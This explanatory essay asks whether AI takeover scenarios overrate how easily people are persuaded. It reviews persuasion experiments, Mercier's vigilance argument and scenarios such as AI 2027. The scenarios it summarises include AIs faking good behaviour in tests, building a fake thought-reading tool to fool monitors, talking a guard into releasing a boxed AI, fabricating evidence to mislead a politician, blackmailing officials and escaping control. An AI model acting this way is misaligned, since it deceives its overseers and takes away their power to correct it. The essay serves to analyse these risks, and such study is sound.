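# Do AI takeover scenarios rely on an unrealistic view of how easily people are persuaded?

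## The dispute and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes, and people cannot take it back. Many accounts of how this could happen include a step in which the AI persuades someone to help, such as an engineer who hands over a password or a minister who shelves a law. An AI that exists only as software needs something to act for it in the physical world, and a willing human is an obvious candidate.

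Critics think this step assumes too much. They cite what political scientists call minimal effects, the finding that campaigns and media change few people's votes or firm opinions. They also cite the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people have mental checks on whom and what to believe. Defenders answer that an AI could persuade better than any campaign, or that it would need to win over only a few people. The underlying disagreement is about persuadability, meaning how far, how often and for how long communication can change a person's beliefs or actions.

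Two remarks from 2023 illustrate the dispute over how persuasive AI could become. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct "10 words that will make me kill myself". He added, "Words don't work that way." That October Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Lee reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023).

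These claims are compatible, since Caplan denied that words can do one extreme thing, while Altman predicted that AI would outdo people at something people already do. Wiblin immediately agreed with Caplan but still worried about AI. He then argued that machines no smarter than smart humans could overwhelm us through numbers alone, since software copies itself faster than people have children. That didn't worry Caplan either, so long as people program the machines to serve human ends. Neither Wiblin's nor Caplan's overall view of the danger depended on the ten words.

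Altman returned to the subject two years later in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). By then his worry had changed. He described models that "accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, everyone talks to the same system, which keeps learning from those conversations and, without any intention, subtly convinces people of something. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

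### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communication alone, without payment or threats. This is close to ordinary usage. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, similarly describes persuasion as getting people "to do, believe, or say particular things".

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) make much the same distinction for AI. They describe a rationally persuasive system as one that relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, and a manipulative system as one that takes advantage of cognitive biases or misrepresents information. The distinction depends on the method, whatever the result. A chatbot that invents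 a diagnosis to get a smoker to quit has manipulated the smoker. But if a chatbot uses accurate facts and valid arguments to persuade an official to adopt a disastrous policy, it hasn't manipulated anyone, so detecting lies is not enough to protect against harmful persuasion.

Payment and threats work differently, by changing what a person stands to gain or lose. The person's beliefs can stay the same. Impersonation is a borderline case. It uses only words, and the deception makes it manipulation, but it relies mainly on trust the victim already has in someone else. An employee who wires money to a fake boss was already willing to obey the real one. Security specialists use the term social engineering for tricking a person into giving access, money or help, often through false identity or pressure.

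In online arguments about "superpersuasion", people often group all of this together, sometimes adding hypnosis and drugs, while newcomers picture plain talk that somehow always wins. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a month-long stunt that shows how much it matters which meaning is used. A writer for Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, opened a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes". The writer promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and allowed any method short of violence and other crimes. A couple of hundred people traded. Some threatened bad ratings, one threatened to cut off his toes, and others offered cat pictures. One man sent long messages every day, alternately aggressive and conciliatory, and eventually turned up in person. On the last day several users pledged large gifts to charity, and the writer gave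 in, an outcome the writer would have given a chance of about 20%. Donations came to about $4,000, and the writer guessed that half of that might have been given anyway.

This was partly persuasion, since the writer credits the daily messages and a family story as well as the donations. But one reader objected that if anyone with $4,000 can buy the result, it isn't a very good experiment. The writer partly agrees that a test doesn't show much if it depends on how much money an AI has for bribes. The experiment also had only one subject, who was asked for a small concession, set the standard for success, and wanted the month to be interesting.

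If "superpersuasion" includes bribes and blackmail, Caplan's remark no longer applies, because nobody doubts that money and fear move people. But the claim then depends on how much money the AI controls, whose secrets it holds, and how well banks and police do their jobs. Research on election campaigns has almost no bearing on any of that. A defender who uses the wide sense to show that superpersuasion is possible, and the narrow sense to show that it is cheap and works on anyone, is treating two different claims as one. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating the fact that leaflets barely move voters as strong evidence against a scenario in which the AI simply hires a contractor.

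Trust also makes it hard to say what counts as persuasion. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (a misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended), people will have good reason to believe what a very capable AI tells them and will find it hard to notice when something is off, so the usual picture of a salesman working on a customer is wrong. This could fairly be called deference rather than persuasion. It still fits the definition above, since communication changes the belief, but people believe the AI mainly because of its record of being right, and its eloquence matters little. Altman's accidental takeover looks more like this than like a sales pitch.

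### A ladder of persuasive power

Participants in online forums on AI risk have sorted persuasive power into rungs, roughly as follows:

1. Below human. The AI does worse than a friend or a reasonably good salesman would.
2. Ordinary human. It does about as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the top seller at a local car dealership.
3. Charismatic leader. It can give people goals they would never have had otherwise, up to devoting their lives to a cause, as a few historical figures managed with some people in some places.
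4. Beyond any human. It might get there by applying a charismatic leader's power to huge numbers of people at once, with a separate pitch for each. Or it might get individuals to do certain things wholly out of character, by means that seem uncanny to onlookers. Limits remain on what it can make them do.
5. Control of any behaviour. The right words or sounds produce any act the listener's body can perform.

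Writers use "superpersuasion" for two different abilities on this ladder. Superhuman persuasion means moving people more, on average, than the best human persuaders do in the same setting. Unlimited persuasion, which belongs at or near the top rung, is the far stronger ability to get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything.

What counts as superhuman persuasion depends on the setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale. Clark (2026) put "Superpersuasion" in the headline for this result in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, and the word is accurate in the narrow sense of outperforming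 humans at the same task. But even the best-performing human group, debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them, shifted opinions by less than ten points on average. Because humans change opinions so little in one short chat, an AI can outperform them there and still be far from able to do something like found a religion.

The Manifold writer would set the harder test of getting someone to do something they have deliberately decided not to do. Beating debaters on policy questions doesn't settle whether an AI could do that.

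So Caplan and Altman can both be right. Caplan's example sits on the fifth rung, and he allowed the AI only ten words. Altman's prediction requires only that AI be more persuasive than people. *Slightly super persuasion will do* defends takeover scenarios by arguing that an AI a little better than history's successful power-seekers could get far by working through human proxies. Showing that the fifth rung is unrealistic does not answer that argument. Equally, evidence that AI in a chat window persuades people better than canvassers do does not justify a scenario in which every guard obeys.

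### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the numbers in this debate come from one basic design. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people first rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, ChatGPT on a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations begin. The control group shows how much ratings change just from answering the same question twice or chatting with a machine.

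An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a group starts at an average of 40 and stands at 48 after talking with a persuader, while its control group goes from 40 to 41. The persuaded group rose by 8 points, but it would probably have risen by 1 anyway. The effect is

(48 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 7 percentage points.

Suppose the researchers ask everyone again six months later and find the two groups at 43 and 41. The effect has fallen from 7 points to 2. This decline is called decay, and it can be steeper in real cases. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

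We can infer little about individuals from an average effect. An average effect of 7 points could mean that everybody moved by 7 points, or that one person in seven moved by 49 points and the other six didn't move. The difference matters little in an election if both patterns change the same number of votes, but it matters a great deal for a plot that needs one devoted accomplice.

Beliefs are also easier to shift on a survey slider than in life, so some researchers measure what people do. In these studies, the percentage-point effect is the difference between groups in the share who act. If 12% of people exposed to a persuasive message sign a petition and 9% of the control group do, the effect is 3 percentage points, a relative increase of one third. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a change in behaviour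 can't be inferred from a large change in opinion. They therefore ran a separate test in which participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

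### Five questions for the evidence

Giving away a few pence after a ten-minute chat is real behaviour, but it is a far smaller act than betraying an employer. Asking the same five questions about each piece of evidence helps show how widely its findings apply.

People differ enormously in how easily they are persuaded, and takeover scenarios seldom depend on persuading the average person. Altman told Cowen that well over 99% of adults are fine with a chatbot that plays along with a delusion in a story or a role-play, and that a tiny share are not. Their importance to a takeover scenario depends on whether any of them holds a position the AI needs.

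How easily people are persuaded depends on what they are being persuaded to do. The Manifold writer observes that keeping someone scrolling for a few more seconds is much easier than getting them to reveal confidential information, which is much easier than getting them to betray their family. A result about one of these does not carry over to the next.

Requests differ in how much people stand to lose by agreeing to them. People lose nothing by moving a slider, and the donors in the charity experiment gave away money the researchers had just handed them. An accomplice in a takeover might risk losing a career or going to prison.

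It matters how long persuasion has to last, because its effects fade. This ruins a plan that needs people to stay loyal for years, but not one that needs someone to hold a door open for a minute.

How easily people are persuaded may also depend on whether anyone is arguing the other side. In most experiments, nobody argues back. In the Manifold market people did, and the writer came to think of persuasion as thermostatic, meaning that the harder one side pushed, the more effort the other side put in. A reader responded with the example of a party where one person tells another to have a beer, others join in, and soon the whole room is chanting.

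## What takeover scenarios ask of people

Takeover scenarios differ greatly in what their writers think an AI would need from people. In some, the AI persuades one resistant guard. In others, it steers leaders who trust its advice, or wins over the public at large. Often it hires or deceives helpers who never change their minds about anything important, and a few scenarios involve no persuasion. All of these are stories, so they can't prove that people would behave as the characters do.

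### The resistant guard

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom names six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over the world. One is social manipulation, useful "for escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging desired courses of action". The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that only beat the best human debater would fall far short.

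In Bostrom's sample takeover, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it eventually does most of that work alone. It may also gain any superpowers it lacked, since an AI that is good at AI research could build its own social skills. Then it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans.

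People matter mainly during the secret preparation. They have to keep believing the AI is harmless, and if they have confined it, somebody may have to let it out. The AI could try to persuade a guard, as in the "AI box" role-plays, where one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Many readers picture this kind of escape, but Bostrom also lists hacking, so the plan could still go ahead if the guard refused.

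The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed Bostrom's inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" The objection has some force in the guard's case, because being far cleverer than someone doesn't obviously help if that person has orders to refuse whatever you say.

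Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed something closer to a test in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model. A person is told that an AI may be lying to them or trying to manipulate them, then talks to its charismatic avatar for as long as they like. The AI has achieved what Barnes calls highly competent persuasion if there is about an even chance that the person trusts it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AIs could plan strategically over long periods, and described the numbers as "very made-up".

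Unlocking a door for an AI takes much more than trusting it for a few days. But Barnes's definition suggests that the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone permanently, as long as people come back to it before the effect wears off.

In 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, which describes a takeover almost month by month. In a note on superpersuasion, the group imagines a sceptic asking whether a machine will type something that "hacks my brain and convinces me to betray my country". The group answers "Well, maybe!", but isn't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so the story doesn't include it.

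### Leaders and an adviser who is usually right

*AI 2027* describes "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", done extremely well. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using it. Humans make the case for continuing, which is that the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, which branches off at this decision and leaves humans in control.

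Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears, while supplying plenty of reassuring evidence. In an example from a side note in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign.

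In the scenario, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within months, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Agent-5 trades favours among politicians and may blackmail an especially stubborn official if it is sure it won't be caught. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Human opinion no longer matters by the time Agent-5's successor releases biological weapons in 2030.

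For most of AI 2027, people only have to carry on as they are. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and the officials enjoy using an AI that serves them superbly. AI 2027 says that in late 2027 humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. The plot therefore depends on many people not intervening, which is easy for each of them on any given day. It also depends on every safeguard failing, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

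*AI 2027* claims that its story would make sense even if Agent-5 had only the political skill and charisma of a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible, but mainly because Agent-5 relies so heavily on abilities no lobbyist has, such as producing a convincing fake of a scientific instrument or giving better advice than every human expert on every subject a minister asks about.

The fullest argument for this kind of influence is the 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Its writer has run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, in which players must decide how persuasive the AIs are once the AIs do every remote job better than humans and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The writer thinks most players guess too low because they picture a salesman rather than a source they have good reason to trust.

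In the writer's example, a busy politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping to salvage the situation, and the politician learns to listen when it objects.

Later the AI falsely reports that the politician's longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, the lie gathers support. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves a lot of his job to his own AI. The politician's AI fabricates a think tank report, full of compelling graphs, purporting to show that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently misguided. The politician also receives constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demanding action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician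 asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI offers the weakest counterarguments it can find. By now six other sources seem to confirm the story, and all trace back in some way to the same AI.

The politician may agonise over the decision, remember times when the AI was wrong, and still side with it because it is the most capable adviser available. The writer thinks the politician often won't agonise at all, because the AI has said many surprising things that turned out to be true and this claim seems no different.

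The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The writer expects such an AI to get most people to do something "slightly crazy", like dropping a trusted aide, but doubts that it could, or would need to, convince them that 1+1=3. The writer also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive and that nobody has taken precautions.

The essay's writer answers three objections. One is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The writer replies that adoption is well under way. In January 2026, for example, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

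Another objection is that people are stubborn about beliefs they have reason to avoid. The writer finds that most of the things that shape belief favour the AI. It has a good record, the politician's colleagues also consult it, it can repeat a claim many times, and it knows what kinds of evidence have convinced the politician before. It can also present a request as good for the politician's constituents and re-election. The AI would have the most trouble persuading officials who actively check its claims, but the writer doesn't expect most officials to do so.

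The last objection is that the truth will come out. The writer points to how long tobacco executives kept insisting that smoking was safe. An AI that filters and summarises a politician's reading can leave out the corrections. If someone harmed by the lie complains in person, the politician hears one argument against many. A rival AI might expose the lie if it is willing and able to. But a politician who sees two AIs contradict each other might dismiss it as a glitch or side with the one they prefer, and anyone who becomes wary of all AIs will work more slowly than competitors who don't. The writer suggests having AIs with conflicting goals catch each other's lies, and not giving copies of an AI across a government a large shared memory that they could use to coordinate.

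In the discussion under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader objected that politicians already have human technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own fields and have political biases. The reader argued that these advisers have quite a bit of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and they haven't been deadly to democracies. The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless things became so confusing that leaders had to defer to the AIs on everything.

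The writer answered that human experts seldom reach many decision-makers at once, and that the politicians they advise still do nearly all the important thinking about whom to believe. An AI would be an executive assistant as well as an expert, and much of what a leader reads would pass through it. When asked for a specific catastrophic decision, the writer had no guess, but said that many individually harmless decisions might add up to a disaster.

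The reader then agreed that very capable AIs would strongly tempt people to defer to them, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. We can learn little from experiments with leaflets and short chats about how people respond to a source that has given them good advice for a year. We would learn more by finding out how often officials check what an AI tells them, and whether they can ask anyone who doesn't get information from the same AI. In the example, a frank talk between the politician and the adviser might have been enough to expose the lie.

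Another reader cited a real case from Britain, where police banned Israeli fans from a football match partly because an AI had invented an earlier visit by the team. The police believed the invention, which fits the essay's argument. But the mistake was discovered, and the local police chief resigned. That is only mildly reassuring, since no AI was trying to hide the mistake.

### Backing a human

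An AI could also leave most of the persuading to people. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could choose "a portfolio of human proxies", help all of them, and put more effort into the ones who made progress. Its writer points to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as examples of humans who took over nations. The writer was replying to a friend who thought there is something like an efficient market for power, in which societies notice strange new tactics and push back, whereas attackers can take over software suddenly.

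Stalin got the atomic bomb even though dictators work within limits set by others. An AI that planned to eventually do without humans would need only enough power to have the right factories and weapons built.

A harder objection is that these men may simply have turned up at the right moment, in which case nobody could repeat their success on purpose. The writer answers that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Lenin failed for years until a war created an opening, and an AI could also wait for one. It might not have to wait long, since AI could cause a crisis through mass unemployment.

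On whether an AI could find recruits, the writer points to people with "AI psychosis", delusions associated with heavy chatbot use, some of whom wreck their lives for no gain. The writer admits these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect healthier people too.

An AI might also gain more from persuading the head of one AI company than from winning over a mass movement. Heads of AI companies tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone else they are biased towards things they helped to make. An AI that controlled such a company could put spyware in the code the company's models write for customers, and could reach almost a billion people through its chat service.

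Readers raised several objections. One suspected that superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has had a long time to optimise human persuasion. Another noted that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. A third argued that the pursuit of power over others is zero-sum, so if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for it and power might be more evenly spread.

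Someone also asked what the AI would do with its new power if it still couldn't run civilisation without humans. The reply was that it would convince everyone that alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue the goals people intend, was solved. It would then speed up the building of robots that could run civilisation without humans, and take over.

The dictators show that people sometimes take over countries, but not that an AI could pick a likely candidate and make him win, because most people with such ambitions fail, as the writer concedes. Backing many candidates improves the odds only if the failures do the AI little harm, and a failed plotter may be arrested and tell the police who was helping him. A proxy who succeeds has an army and may pursue his own aims. The writer expects AI surveillance to help future dictators control their subordinates, but that doesn't explain how the AI would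 control the dictator.

### A mass public

Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which the head of an AI company rises to political power with the help of a superintelligence. An AI could use the same method to take power itself. In a discussion of the scenario, Kastner describes nudges "highly personalized to demographics and individuals", based on what the AI learns about each person's emotional triggers. The company head also takes credit for the benefits the AI brings, some real and some illusory. Kastner considered "mind-hacking" possible but left it out. An earlier version had a military coup instead of the political campaign.

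Research on campaigns bears most directly on the nudges. Kastner finds them plausible because social media and disinformation already seem to shape many people's opinions. Barnes, who was also worried about AI persuasion, thought the effects of social media were "probably overblown". If Barnes is right, Kastner's nudges would have to work far better than anything before them. The real benefits are different, since voters who back someone because they have become richer are responding to something closer to payment than to persuasion.

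Barnes put more weight on the time AI could spend talking with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than any advertisement does, but human persuaders have only so many hours for personal conversation, a limit AI would remove. In one of Barnes's examples, a person forms an emotional bond over some months with an AI companion tailored to them. The companion then influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. In another, an assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that its user turns to it on questions they can't check and lets it summarise the news. Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AIs could plan over long periods.

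Barnes was concerned mainly about aggressive ideologies holding on to their followers more firmly, rather than about a plot by an AI. In the worst case, this stronger hold would lead to isolated groups that couldn't cooperate, or to stable authoritarian rule. Barnes judged persuasion, as a separate threat, to be about ten times smaller than the standard danger of misaligned AI. But the two overlap. Barnes roughly estimated that persuasion across whole societies would play a significant part in about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure, and that almost all such scenarios would involve some deception.

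In a milder version of this worry, persuasion tools improve gradually and defences lag a little behind, which could make a society somewhat worse at reasoning together. The society would then be slower to notice that its AI systems were dangerous. This could happen even if very few people changed their votes and nobody obeyed an AI or joined a movement.

### Helpers who keep their convictions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists eleven factors and mechanisms that could matter when an AI seeks power, rather than telling one story. He does this partly to show that getting power "is non-trivial". One of the eleven is human labour, which an AI could obtain through payment, promises, coercion or persuasion. The persuasion might take the form of "highly optimized content, deception, or moral/ideological appeal". Carlsmith lists broader social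 influence separately, with examples such as lobbying, stirring up mistrust and supporting particular politicians.

An AI could get much of this labour without changing anyone's convictions. Carlsmith mentions that an AI could hide behind a shell company or pretend to be human. A technician who assembles equipment for such a company is mistaken only about who the customer is, and otherwise works as usual. Whether this works depends on how carefully banks and suppliers check their customers, and on whether the police notice.

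The AIs wouldn't need superhuman ability either. Other writers expand Wiblin's worry about numbers into a scenario in which companies run enormous numbers of AIs with roughly human skills. Some of the AIs earn money. Others look for people willing to rent servers and property for them, using bribes, threats, lies or sincere promises of good treatment later. They make so many attempts that the plan could work even if most people refused.

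The number of helpers an AI needs also depends on what machines can do. Carlsmith expects that an AI could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers. Where workers are needed, they don't have to support the AI's goals. In *AI 2027*, people who have lost their jobs move to special economic zones for very high salaries and build factories while an AI called Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and glasses.

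In takeover scenarios, people usually have to put the AI to use first. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term goals of its own would have reason to behave well in tests so that its developers would release it. It would be deceiving people through its behavior, and those people already hope that the product is safe.

Carlsmith compares building advanced AI to scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, but they would seize power if they saw the chance. Even people who knew this would be tempted to use them in a pandemic or to beat a rival, without anyone having to persuade them. Carlsmith still thinks people might well catch and correct such AI systems in time, especially since the world would by then have better defences, some of them run by AI.

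*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book's illustrative story, about an AI called Sable, includes a global pandemic in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story. A disease can spread without its victims being persuaded of anything, so in any scenario with an engineered pandemic, the human help that matters is in making and releasing the pathogen. Laboratory staff could provide that help without knowing what they were working on.

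### Scenarios without persuasion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, less money will flow to workers. Companies that insist on human oversight will lose out to those that don't, so a manager who hands a decision to a machine may simply be trying to keep up. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to their citizens.

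Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does involve some persuasion. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In the most extreme case in their chapter on culture, they imagine "sophisticated manipulation systems that can reliably override human judgment and values". That would be close to unlimited persuasion, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because they think the economy and the state could each drift away from human interests separately.

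The weaknesses of this argument have little to do with how easily people are persuaded. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human power declines. A critic could also ask whether governments would do nothing while their citizens lost their incomes.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a faster route to takeover, though the plotters are human. A coup leader normally has to win over soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or report the plan. AI systems loyal to the leader could do those jobs instead, "eliminating the need to gain human supporters". A misaligned AI that controlled the same systems would have the same advantage.

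### With persuasion capped at the human level

Suppose an AI could never persuade anyone better than the best human could in the same setting. Few of the texts give numbers of people or lengths of time, so most of the figures below are inferences from their plots.

| What the scenario asks for | Target | Number of people | Cost to them | Time available | Does it work under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
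| Releasing a confined AI (*Superintelligence 8*) | A guard | One or a few | A job, perhaps prison | Hours to months | Uncertain, but hacking is an alternative |
| Continuing to trust an AI (*AI 2027*) | A committee, then senior officials | Ten, then probably hundreds | Little on any one day | Months to years | Yes, according to its writers |
| Dropping a trusted aide (*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*) | A politician | One at a time, perhaps across a government | The loss of an ally | About a month | Probably, thanks to the AI's record |
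| Taking power with an AI's help (*Slightly super persuasion will do*) | Ambitious politicians or heads of AI companies | A handful, plus their followers | Severe if they fail | Years | Possibly, but not reliably |
| Supporting a would-be ruler (Kastner) | The public | Millions | Little at first | Months to years | Doubtful on nudges alone |
| Relying on a companion or assistant (*Risks from AI persuasion*) | Users | Millions | Little on any one day | Months | Yes, if people spend enough time with it |
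| Doing jobs for an AI (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*) | Contractors, dupes and accomplices | A few to thousands | Little, or prison if they knowingly commit crimes | Hours to years | Yes |
| Handing work and decisions to AI (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nobody in particular | Most of society | Gradual loss of income and influence | Years or decades | Yes |
| Replacing personnel with loyal AI (Forethought) | Nobody | None beyond the plotters | None | Not applicable | Yes |

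The cap on persuasion most weakens scenarios in which an AI must persuade a guard who has orders to refuse, or convert the public quickly. Most of the other scenarios could still work, but they rely on something else that could also fail. An AI that acts as a trusted adviser needs a long record of good advice and a client who doesn't check it, and an AI that pays people to help needs money that nobody traces.

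The cap also doesn't limit how many people an AI can talk to. A skilled human persuader can hold only so many conversations a day, while an equally skilled AI could talk to millions of people at once and look for the few who are willing to help. For a scenario that needs only a few accomplices, this may matter more than any gain in eloquence. How much such a gain would add is unsettled. The eight researchers surveyed by Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be.

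## Arguments for and against a limit on persuasion

Writers disagree about whether the ability to persuade has a limit near the human level. Hugo Mercier makes the best-developed argument that it does, starting from how listeners respond to persuasion.

### Mercier's case

Mercier made the argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and applied it to AI in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He begins with an evolutionary point, which he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Senders would evolve to stop sending messages if they gained nothing, and receivers would evolve to ignore messages that mostly harmed them, much as cave animals can lose their sight.

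Even enemies can communicate if a signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs to show that they would probably outrun them. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal. But a foetus has no reliable way to signal how much food it needs. According to Mercier, the foetus and mother both release large amounts of hormones that counteract each other, and the mother ends up giving about as much food as she would have given anyway.

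Mercier concludes that humans can't have evolved to be gullible. He also rejects the idea of an arms race in which trusting ancestors gradually became suspicious. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, usually ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans accept far more information from each other than any other ape does, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it, using what he calls open vigilance.

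People compare a claim with what they already know and reject it if the two clash, unless they hear a good argument or trust the speaker. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has reason to tell it, so people don't trust even a brother's advice to fold when they are playing poker against him. In experiments where people guess a number, such as the length of the Nile, and then see someone else's guess, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. Mercier says that tired people tend to stop changing their minds, and that attempts to convert starved and exhausted prisoners during the Korean War failed almost completely.

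Wiblin asked about AIs that write endless propaganda, or write it better than any human could. Mercier answered that the main limit is people's attention, since the internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read. Hiring a person to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, and getting many people to read it costs much more. An AI might one day write a more persuasive book than any human author, but few people would read it, and most of them would already have strong views.

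Wiblin suggested that people who fear being tricked stop listening. If anyone can produce slick content, people stop treating slickness as evidence. In the worst case, with no trustworthy sources left, he expected "mass indifference and mass stubbornness" rather than mass persuasion. Mercier agreed but thought trustworthy sources would survive because some people will always want the truth. He said he wasn't worried about AI making public debate worse, and added that he didn't know much about language models.

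This is a good argument against a plan to convert the public with a flood of messages from strangers. It also applies to a guard who knows that the AI may be lying. It is weaker against an AI that people consult by choice, because that AI already has the attention a propagandist would have to buy. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* put ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day.

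The evolutionary argument is also about average outcomes, and a listener can benefit from a source for years, have every reason to keep trusting it, and still be badly harmed by a single lie. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* similarly argues that an AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be vigilant all the time.

Mercier also distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which they may hold sincerely without acting on them. Someone who has seen the boss shredding documents holds the first kind, and is afraid and keeps quiet, while people who say the CIA organised the September 11 attacks seldom behave as if the CIA might kill them for saying so. An AI could therefore spread a strange doctrine widely without getting anyone to help it. But Mercier says people check less carefully when a belief doesn't matter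 much to them, and in the slower takeover scenarios people mostly have to accept things that seem unimportant at the time.

### What does change minds

Mercier accepts that opinions can change. Support for gay marriage has grown in most Western countries over about 40 years, both because younger people replaced older ones and because individuals changed their minds. He attributes these changes of mind to repeated conversations with family, friends and colleagues, although he admits that the evidence is indirect. Such people can answer objections and describe their own experiences, and listeners have little reason to distrust them.

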